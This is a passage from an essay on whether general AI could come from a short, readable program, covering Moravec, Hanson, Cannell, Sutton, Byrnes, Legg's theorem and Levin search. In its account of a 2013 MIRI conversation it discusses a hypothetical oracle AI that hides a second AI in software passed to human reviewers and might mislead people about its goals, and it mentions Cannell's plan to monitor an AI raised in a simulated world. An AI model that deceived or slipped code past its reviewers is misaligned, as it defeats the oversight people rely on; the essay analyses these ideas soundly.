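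This is a rough way to measure a brain. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that the retina is unusual and highly specialised tissue. He counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons and got a figure a hundred times higher. But a hundredfold error has little effect on a forecast based on exponential growth. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec assumed in his reply to Hanson, the error moves the date by less than seven years.

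Yudkowsky thought the figure was too high. He suspected that an AI of about human ability could run on an ordinary desktop from 2008, or maybe even 1996, because neurons fire slowly and he thought the brain's evolved design was poor. He called this a very rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

Moravec forecast the hardware well. He noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, several years earlier than he had forecast. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But he had calculated the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and training one takes far more.

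He was not forecasting today's neural networks either. In 1998 he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots. He thought the brain had to use huge numbers of slow components, but a robot with a fast processor did not. He expected companies to develop robot minds by trial and error, in stages that roughly followed the evolution of animals.

### Hanson and the store of content

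Hanson's mischievous first question to Moravec in 1998 was why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, one shouldn't fire nearly all the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec answered by comparing two groups of researchers. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers, each with a machine costing $10 million a year, would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Much of the progress in computing had depended on luck, he argued, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Although he was a leading advocate of raw computing power, he thought AI would also take many separate human contributions.

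Hanson also asked about Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec had shown that progress followed computing power in chess and in the recognition of images, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computation. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, so faster machines might not help. Moravec partly agreed, replying that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

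By his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had made knowledge the centre of his forecast. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood years before nearly anyone else what computer tools would look like, and he planned to use each tool to build better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart. A useful tool needs a few big ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

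Hanson thought the same was true of minds. He was sympathetic to Cyc and to its founder Douglas Lenat's view that AI researchers spent too much time adjusting the design of their programs and too little filling them with content. He concluded that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and that new general designs would add little.

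This describes a modern language model quite well, since its code is short and its weights are vast. A large community supplied the content too, by writing the text on which companies trained the models. But Hanson had admired a project whose staff entered facts one at a time, in readable sentences. His argument explains why a capable system would have to be large. It gives no reason for its contents to be opaque. (In the same debate he also described a future in which companies scan human brains and run copies of them.)

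### Cannell and the brain as a learner

Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, argued that the brain learns nearly all of the mind's content with one general method. In his account, the brain has at birth the learning machinery, a rough layout, some simple reflexes and a system of rewards, and it learns the rest from experience.

Cannell argued against evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolution had built for particular jobs, like recognising faces or avoiding predators. Their view implied that the brain was a kludge and that engineers might have to build many separate abilities, whereas Cannell's implied that engineers needed only a good learning procedure and the right data.

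His best evidence was an experiment on ferrets, published in 2000. Researchers rerouted the nerves from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as normal. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision.

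He also argued that the human genome is too small to hold a full wiring diagram of the brain. Genes can specify each connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but the first visual area of the human brain alone has about 200 million. For a network of that size, the genome can only specify a pattern to repeat, so the details must come from somewhere else.

A reader replied that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can permanently remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Many newborn animals can do complicated things straight away. The neural networks of 2015 also needed enormous numbers of examples to learn what people learn from a few, which suggests people start with more built in. Cannell answered that damage to a computer also destroys whatever software was on the damaged part, and that animals with small brains and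 short lives have less to gain from learning.

The ferret results are strong evidence against the idea that each patch of the cortex has its own fixed program, but they do not show that evolution left the whole mind blank. The forecast about AI does not depend on that stronger claim, because a general learning procedure could work in a machine even if people turned out to have many inborn abilities.

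Cannell's estimates were also reasonable. He wrote that a single graphics chip could train a network with about 10 billion connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, so matching it would take about 10,000 chips, which he thought a large organisation might soon be able to manage. He expected the starting code to be small but warned against summing up a practical learner in a few lines of mathematics. He called AIXI "dumb as a rock" in practice.

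He did not expect to read the finished mind part by part. He thought developers would control an AI by choosing its experiences, and would raise it in a virtual world that it took to be real. Hidden monitors would copy its thoughts into searchable logs, but he did not explain how to turn a learned mind's activity into something people could search.

### Christiano and Sutton

Paul Christiano's essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) argued more cautiously that developers might reach AGI with methods much like those they already had. A large neural network might reproduce the judgements that people make in an instant. Developers could connect it to simple mechanisms for memory and attention, then train the whole system by imitation and reward. Christiano called the result "prosaic" AGI because it would involve no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

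He presented this as a possibility to prepare for. It is relevant to the hope that builders would understand their AI, because it describes people who succeed in building AI while learning surprisingly little about intelligence.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), explained in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) why researchers keep choosing the wrong methods. If the price of computing halves every year, a fixed budget buys only eight times as much after three years, so a researcher who wants better results within a three-year project does well to build in human knowledge about the problem. After 20 years the same budget buys about a million times as much. By then a general method that can use all the extra computing, through search or learning, has overtaken the specialised one, whose built-in knowledge often makes it harder to scale up. Sutton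 saw this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build only the methods that can find and capture this complexity instead of trying to write it down themselves. He wanted the learning procedure to be simple and general, but he expected whatever it produced to be complicated.

Sutton's rule is a matter of degree, since every learning procedure has some assumptions built in. Networks for recognising pictures, for example, usually assume that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in the others. He accepted assumptions of this kind but objected to building in much more.

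### The conversation of October 2013

Some of these disagreements came up in person on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), met three outsiders to discuss its strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a biophysics researcher there. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

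Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, said early on that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", narrow AI being AI that does one kind of task. He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a design with behavior they can guarantee, even if an easier design would also fly the plane. MIRI wanted to build AI the second way, but Muehlhauser did not claim that AGI was likely to be built that way if nobody intervened.

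Muehlhauser's phrase doesn't specify how much of the system people would write. He described engineers joining learned components to hand-written ones. Moravec's robots and a larger Cyc would have been closer to a hand-assembled kludge. Cannell, Christiano and Sutton, however, all had in mind trained systems, in which nobody chooses the individual weights.

Amodei himself pointed out that people could not tell exactly what was going on inside the systems that recognise images, but he doubted that an AI with such a component would necessarily be dangerous. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put a Google vision system in an AI that had to be safe, if Google built one as good as human vision.

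Yudkowsky said he basically would, if its makers understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about the world without making decisions. He would be much more nervous about a mass of evolving programs that nobody understood. He thought nearly all the machine learning of the time was fine at the power it then had, but he would worry much more if someone ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the Moon.

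He did care about being able to see inside a system. Programmers who know only that it recognised the last thousand cats have no warning of what it will do in new conditions. If they can trace an answer to a particular setting, they might notice a fault before it matters. Steinhardt thought that a system which broke so easily in new conditions would never become powerful. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the participants' approval, he also held that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to reach human level.

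Yudkowsky and Amodei argued about an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky imagined asking one for the software to run a laboratory that would cure malaria. The code contains the hidden beginning of another AI, with a label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the human reviewers let it through. Amodei replied that the oracle could print out what it expected to happen, and that people would see the difference between a world with a second AI loose in it and one with only a protein laboratory.

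Yudkowsky doubted that the printout would make sense. One of the system's millions of goals, picked at random, might look like gibberish. An English translation could run to five pages because it would have to explain every concept, and it would have to come from the AI itself, which might have reasons to mislead. According to the summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine an oracle's internal state. They made this claim only about oracles, not about large networks in general.

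Yudkowsky said that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called that the linchpin of the whole debate. They then turned to history, and Yudkowsky claimed that AI researchers look first for an algorithm that works and only afterwards try to see inside it. He said they do more of this if it is easy, and otherwise give up and use the algorithm anyway. His example was the decision tree, a program that reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A person can read a single tree, but researchers found that combining many trees gave better answers, and they then had to invent new tools to see what the combination was doing.

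Steinhardt thought the history was more mixed, because getting a system to work requires debugging, which forces programmers to understand some of it, and because people find better ways to look inside systems as they build bigger ones. He also doubted that single decision trees were always readable, since each question may compare an odd mixture of many measurements with a meaningless threshold.

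Then Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt was astonished and told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. This was a year after the ImageNet result. Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were different, because researchers now examined the units in the middle to see what categories the networks were forming. He thought the field had come to prefer theoretical justification and transparent internals over mysterious networks, and Steinhardt agreed.

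Amodei's 2025 account of his company's models suggests that both men were too optimistic about that trend. Yudkowsky's broader historical claim, that researchers usually make something work before they can explain it, has held up better. If it is right, the first system to reach any new level of ability will probably be one its builders do not yet understand, which counts against the idea that understood AI would come first. The people present who expected statistical methods to succeed were more hopeful about looking inside the resulting systems than Yudkowsky, who most wanted AI to be understandable but expected looking inside them to be very hard.

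Amodei asked whether the field would need to give transparency twice, ten times or a hundred times as much attention. Yudkowsky replied that extra effort would help only if the problem of building AI turned out to make transparency easy.

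## The case that a small design is still to be found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and studies the brain's algorithms, argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time.) Unlike most AI safety researchers by 2025, he did not expect AGI to grow out of large language models. He thinks AI companies make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. Like Byrnes, the AI researcher François Chollet forecasts a short AGI program, but he expects people to reach it by a different route.

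Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. It would have to do things like write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. People do this without help from any smarter species, so some algorithm can do it too. He thinks language models never will, however much companies train them.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and they can do work it never evolved for, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argued. A person operating an unfamiliar robot gets much better at it within a few hours. Byrnes expects a future AGI to learn jobs in the same way, so companies would no longer need to engineer AI to fit each task.

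Byrnes places the core mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and like Cannell he regards it as a general learning procedure. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but the theories contradict one another and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that sees, talks and invents new science. So at least one very powerful learning procedure exists that nobody has worked out. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the procedure is short or needs little computation.

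### One graphics card and thirty person-years

Byrnes does think it would take little computation to run. He guesses that training a human-level AGI from scratch would take roughly one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022.

Byrnes's benchmark is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² operations. A card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about six years, or less with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. Byrnes accepts that one card might take many months, and he expects researchers to use more like ten H100 data-centre chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, ten of them would finish in a little over three weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could afford this.

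He based the guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and did not defend it in the essay. Moravec's figure for the brain gives a similar answer. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. But Sandberg's much higher estimate would bring the total to nearly a third of the operations used to train GPT-4, so the forecast of one graphics card depends on which estimate is more accurate.

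Once the new kind of AI does anything that makes it look like a path to AGI, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly everything. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast from 2025, estimated that the same progress would take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take two years at most, and at the low end of his estimate, a single training run might be enough.

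Byrnes expects such a sudden jump because of how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that took very little. Byrnes also points to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. He doubts that a language model trained on text without any grammar would do the same.

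So Byrnes forecasts that most of the difficulty will come before anyone outside the field notices. He thinks the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but admits that nobody knows. He expects it to be much harder to control than language models, and he hopes that the people trying to find the brain's algorithm keep failing until someone has a better plan.

### Why nobody has found it yet

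An obvious objection is that a far better kind of AI would be worth a fortune, so somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in one jump, years after they became possible. He gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These are weak examples, because hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase, whereas companies have spent billions on AI. A better example is causal inference, for which Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework after decades of confusion. Yudkowsky had also cited Pearl's work.

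Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain mathematical function equals zero. The answer determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. When he was writing in 2025, nobody had found a proof, despite a long-standing $1 million prize. His only explanation was that the problem was hard, but he added that the proof didn't have to be intricate, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

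On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The work took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered Claude towards certain approaches while it developed the arguments, and that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Three months earlier, Claude had tried the problem and failed, though it made progress on a related one, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

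The proof supports part of Byrnes's argument. It shows that very able people can look for a valuable answer for 167 years without finding it, even though it exists. The failure to find a simple core is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one.

His suggestion that the answer might be simple has fared worse. The proof's length in Lean exaggerates its complexity, because a mathematician would skip many of the steps that Lean requires, and somebody may yet find a much shorter proof. But Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival draft, written without AI, is 900 pages long, and mathematicians are still working through it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human, including Alpöge, yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians have a huge proof that works and are now trying to turn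 it into an explanation people can follow. If AI follows the same pattern, the large system that nobody understands comes first and any compact version comes later.

The proof also counts against some of what Byrnes wrote about language models. He said that their power came almost entirely from imitating human text, and that this naturally limited them to existing human knowledge, but no human had found this proof. He also expected language models to help AI researchers only as ordinary software tools do, but few such tools outpace a professional mathematician at mathematics. He repeated this expectation in 2026, before the proof.

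If language models can find a proof like this one, they might also find a simple core. Another AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that this earlier proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. A better learning procedure might also be a combination of familiar parts. If models can do this, the objection that somebody would have found a simple core by now will get stronger with every year that AI companies use them for their own research without finding one. Byrnes answers that he doesn't much care whether people or language models make the discovery, because he mainly worries about what happens afterwards.

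None of this refutes his claim that language models will never become AGI. In June 2026 he compared them to chess engines, which get better every year but will never take over the world. Mathematics fits the comparison fairly well. A computer can check proofs automatically, so a company can train a model on an endless supply of problems and mark its answers reliably, but nobody can check business plans that way. *Understanding AI* also raised the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond subjects like maths and coding.

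### What the genome limits

Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Most of this has nothing to do with the brain. In a chatroom conversation published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky started from a rounded 750 megabytes and assumed that 90% of it was junk and that 10% of the remaining 75 megabytes describes how to wire up neurons, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. Both percentages are guesses. One reader thought both were too high, but the two errors might roughly cancel.

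A language model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times the size of the whole genome and more than 250,000 times Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. One could argue from this difference that today's AI is far larger than it needs to be and that a compact replacement must exist.

But this compares a finished network with the instructions for growing one. The adult brain holds much more information than its instructions. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows each of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections 4 bits for its strength and another 4 for which cells it connects. The total is 100 terabytes, fifty times the size of the trillion-weight model. Yudkowsky made the same distinction and thought that the spinal cord alone, with about 70 million neurons, probably holds more information than the wiring instructions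 do. The information that isn't in the instructions comes from a lifetime of moving, looking and reading.

A better comparison for the genome is the code that trains a language model. Karpathy's nanochat is roughly a third of a megabyte, assuming 40 characters a line. It relies on large software libraries, but the genome also relies on a living cell, and Karpathy's much shorter microgpt doesn't need those libraries. So by this measure, AI researchers already have learning procedures smaller than the brain's. The genome argument is good evidence that a short learning procedure can produce general intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that the next one will be shorter than the ones people have.

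It leaves open whether a better procedure would learn faster, from less data. Such a procedure could easily fit in 7.5 megabytes, which is more than twice the length of *War and Peace*. A program of that length could rest on a few elegant ideas or be a kludge. Byrnes has some evidence for the elegant version. The cortex has a repeating structure, and little changed between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ by only about 2%, or some 15 megabytes, and much of that does not concern the brain.

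A reader of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, another LessWrong post, objected that the genome is like the seed of a procedurally generated world in a computer game. A short seed can produce an enormous landscape because the game's program supplies most of the detail. In the body, chemistry and the machinery of the cell play that role. The reply was that a seed cannot create useful design out of nothing. Finding a seed that produces a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would require trying about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

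The reply is right about anything that evolution designed specifically for thinking, because evolution could store it only by selecting DNA. The objection still has some force, because running the genome's program on a computer would also require writing an interpreter for it. Changing programming languages adds a fixed length like this to any description, and nobody knows how large it is in this case.

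Even if Byrnes is right about the size of the core, the mind that grows from it could be as opaque as any language model. Nearly everything an adult knows is in the 100 terabytes. At the time of that conversation, Yudkowsky thought scientists' understanding of how the genome produces something like empathy was hardly better than their understanding of what goes on inside GPT-2. The builders of a brain-like AI would know its learning procedure because they would have written it, but they would have to examine a trained network to find out what it had learned.

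### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to rule out a simple core altogether. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether any program could be both simple and a powerful general predictor. AIXI is simple to state and extremely powerful, but no computer can run it. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that programs that a computer can run face a trade-off between simplicity and predictive power.

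His setting is an endless sequence of bits, x₁x₂x₃…, that some program generates. A predictor is a program that reads the first n bits, always halts, and outputs a guess for the next one. It may take as long as it likes. It "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, so that after some point every guess is right. As before, K stands for description length. The theorem is:

If a predictor p learns every computable sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c

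The constant c does not depend on n or on the predictor, so a program that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every bit. The first bit, x₁, is the opposite of what p guesses when given the empty sequence, and each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing all the bits before it. If p starts by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the construction gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…, which is one of the simplest sequences there is.

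The program that generates the bad sequence ω consists of p plus a short wrapper that flips its predictions. If the wrapper takes c bits, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(ω) > n, because p never learns ω. So n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, which proves the theorem. The theorem still holds if p outputs probabilities, because the wrapper can pick the bit to which p gives a lower probability.

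Legg concluded that elegant and highly general theories of prediction that a computer could carry out "simply do not exist". Two other results in the same paper show that this conclusion depends heavily on requiring a predictor to work for every sequence, so it may not rule out Byrnes's simple core.

A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has no short description, but a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. The theorem rules out a simple program that learns all complex sequences, but one that learns a great many of them could still exist.

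The other, more important result is that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that is not extraordinarily slow to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then takes the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the bits seen so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. This works for any sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps to the nth bit, at least from some point on. Any program that generates a sequence the predictor cannot learn must therefore keep exceeding that limit, which is more than 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit. There is no reason to think that what an AI needs to predict, such as speech, weather or customers' behaviour, includes such sequences.

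The short predictor is useless in practice, however, because by the hundredth bit it would need around 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg also noted that his theorem has versions for measures of complexity that take running time into account. A fast predictor fails on some sequence that is about as fast to generate, because flipping a guess takes almost no computation. But that sequence still comes from an opponent who has a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of each prediction. An AI might meet such an opponent in a game or a fight, but most of the natural world is not adversarial.

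So the theorem does not refute Byrnes. It shows that a simple core could succeed only by suiting our world, and that it would fail in some others. The same is presumably true of the human brain.

Legg also proved that mathematicians cannot certify the most powerful predictors. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a limit m such that when n is above m, no proof can establish that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity n. He put m on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. That predictor could then be described in little more than the number of bits needed to write down n, but by the first theorem its shortest description must be about n bits long. Legg inferred that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which was a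 good forecast of how AI research would go. However, the proof covers only predictors that can learn everything up to the limit, so it doesn't rule out people understanding a more modest learner.

### Would the first version be small?

Some people who replied to Byrnes granted that a new kind of AI might be found but expected it to need a lot of computing power at first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the most detail in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt argued that people will have a worse version of a new method before they have the best one, and that the worse version will need far more computation for the same result, which large companies will be able to supply. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster of chips will have trained a system that automates large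 parts of AI research.

He also disputed the example of AlphaZero. Computers took many years to get from the level of ordinary chess and Go players to that of the best. He estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, even if its designers chose the best network for each amount of computation. He also argued that a system with a simple core can still take a lot of work to develop. Much of how modern language models work could be explained in a 30-page guide, he wrote, yet getting them to their present state took many years, and he thought the brain looked much more complicated than that.

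Byrnes replied that a brain-like AI would of course work badly before it worked well, but would not do anything impressive until it was nearly finished. Another commenter doubted this because evolution had built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful on its own. A further commenter gave a reasonable answer. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. The real disagreement is about whether AI researchers would be copying the brain like that or inventing cruder machines of their own, and Byrnes assumes they would be copying the brain.

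Greenblatt also expected developers to mix the new method with imitation, because this would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thought imitation would get in the way, because a person who hears something they don't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He suggested that language models might be like the early Go programs that played fairly well until DeepMind's different approach overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison favours his own view, because it implies that language models will do a large share of human work first, and that the method which beats them will arrive over a year or two and use vast computing resources.

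Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%, taking it to mean that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He thought the huge investment in AI up to 2025 was evidence against the scenario, but only by a factor of about two, since the scenario implies almost nothing about investment.

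Research on how language models became more efficient helps both sides of the dispute. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the important innovations of those years on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, the main reason is that most of the gains come from a few innovations that help more as the amount of computation grows.

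This supports Greenblatt, because a researcher with one graphics card could try an innovation of that kind and see almost no benefit. But it also weakens the idea that progress in AI has to consist of thousands of small improvements, which had been Hanson's reason for expecting it to be slow. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes cited three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July, he called the usual story of many accumulating improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it was true, he wrote, this was because language models depend so heavily on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not. He may be right that the history of one kind of AI is a poor guide to another, but then no history supports his own figure of 0 to 30 person-years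 either, and he gives it as a guess.

Other readers agreed that language models lack something but doubted that it was the cortex. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of a deeper part of the brain, suggested that language models have nothing like these deeper regions. AGI might then look like a language model with some extra parts, so the missing piece could be small, but the complete system would still be enormous.

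### How new would it have to be?

People sometimes argue that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, a basic approach as different from today's as language models were from what came before. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) by asking how much would have to be new. He arranged the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks dating from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. The first AGI will share an ancestor with today's language models, and the further back that ancestor is, the bigger the discovery researchers still have to make.

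Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Even among prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being language models, and Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

To estimate the wait, Alexander used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual form, if the last discovery of a given size came T years ago, the chance that another comes within t years is:

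t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of something equally important is 9/18, or one half, within nine more years and 3/12, or a quarter, within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the chance of a discovery that big is one half within sixteen years and a quarter within a little over five. Alexander regards these waits as upper limits, because far more people now work on AI and AI itself will increasingly help them.

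A rule that uses one date for each kind of discovery gives only a very rough answer. But it shows that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect a long delay, and its dates are close to Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years.

Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what happens next. Alexander thinks new paradigms have mattered because they let AI keep improving with more computing power when the old approach no longer could. He expects that if language models stall, the big companies will try whatever alternatives they already have, and progress will continue from the same point at about the same rate. The new AI would start out large. Byrnes expects a small group to build something that outperforms the companies' large systems on very little hardware.

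Both expect a system that learns most of what it knows, so neither is forecasting AI that anyone could read like Graham's table of words. They disagree about its size and who will build it. Byrnes's forecast is hard to test in advance because he expects the new kind of AI to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so he would predict no sign of it today. The clearest evidence against him would be a language model that does what he says none ever will, and he wrote in 2025 that everyone would probably find out quite soon.

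## Ways to get a readable design without writing it by hand

If there is a short program for general intelligence, a computer could search for it. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples or a specification, and it produces ordinary code. People can read this code line by line even if none of them wrote it, which they can't do with the weights that gradient descent produces. Chollet expects the short AGI program to come from this kind of search. But there are far too many possible programs to try them all, so the search needs a very good way to guess which ones to try.

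### Trying every program

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search through every possible program for one that solves a given problem. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search gives every program a share of the computer's time, so a program that never stops can't hold up the rest. Shorter programs get larger shares.

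The search goes in rounds. In round k, the computer runs every program of up to k bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(k − ℓ) steps, and checks whatever the program prints. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets 4 and a 10-bit program gets 1. In round 11, each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

Suppose a program of l bits prints the right answer after t steps. It gets enough time in about round l + log₂ t. In a programming language where no program is the opening stretch of a longer one, the steps in round k add up to at most 2^k. Each round costs twice as much as the one before, so all the earlier rounds together cost less than the last one. The whole search, apart from checking the answers, therefore takes about

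2^l × t steps,

to within a factor of four. For a program of 20 bits that runs for 1,000 steps, this is about 10⁹ steps, or a second or so on an ordinary computer. For a program of 100 bits that also runs for 1,000 steps, it is about 10³³. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 million years.

Levin's search is nevertheless optimal in the sense that no other method for solving such problems can beat it by more than a constant factor. The constant is 2^l, where l is the length of the other method's program. The same factor appears in the running time of AIXI's time-limited version, and it makes both methods useless for building anything large.

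The formula also shows that better estimates of which programs are likely to be right would shorten the search. Giving a program a 2^(−l) share of the time in effect assumes that shorter programs are more likely to be right. If a better method gives the right program a probability P, and the computer divides its time accordingly, the search takes about t / P steps. For the 100-bit program, a probability of one in a million would cut the search from 10³³ steps to 10⁹.

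Gradient descent doesn't need a guide of this sort because it can calculate from the error which way to move each weight. A search over programs can't do this, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and a program one character away from correct often scores no better than one that is wrong throughout.

### DreamCoder and the growing library

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues presented in 2020, improves its guesses by learning from the problems it has already solved. It builds a library of reusable parts and trains a neural network to predict which parts a new problem will need.

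A library makes programs shorter. Say a language has 32 basic instructions, so choosing one takes 5 bits. A program of 20 instructions then takes 100 bits. If a library adds 32 more parts, each choice takes 6 bits, but the same program might now need only four parts, or 24 bits. The number of programs to try falls from about 10³⁰ to about 17 million.

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three stages:

1. It tries to solve a set of tasks, each of which is usually a few examples of inputs and the correct outputs. It tries programs roughly in the order of the probabilities that the network gives them.
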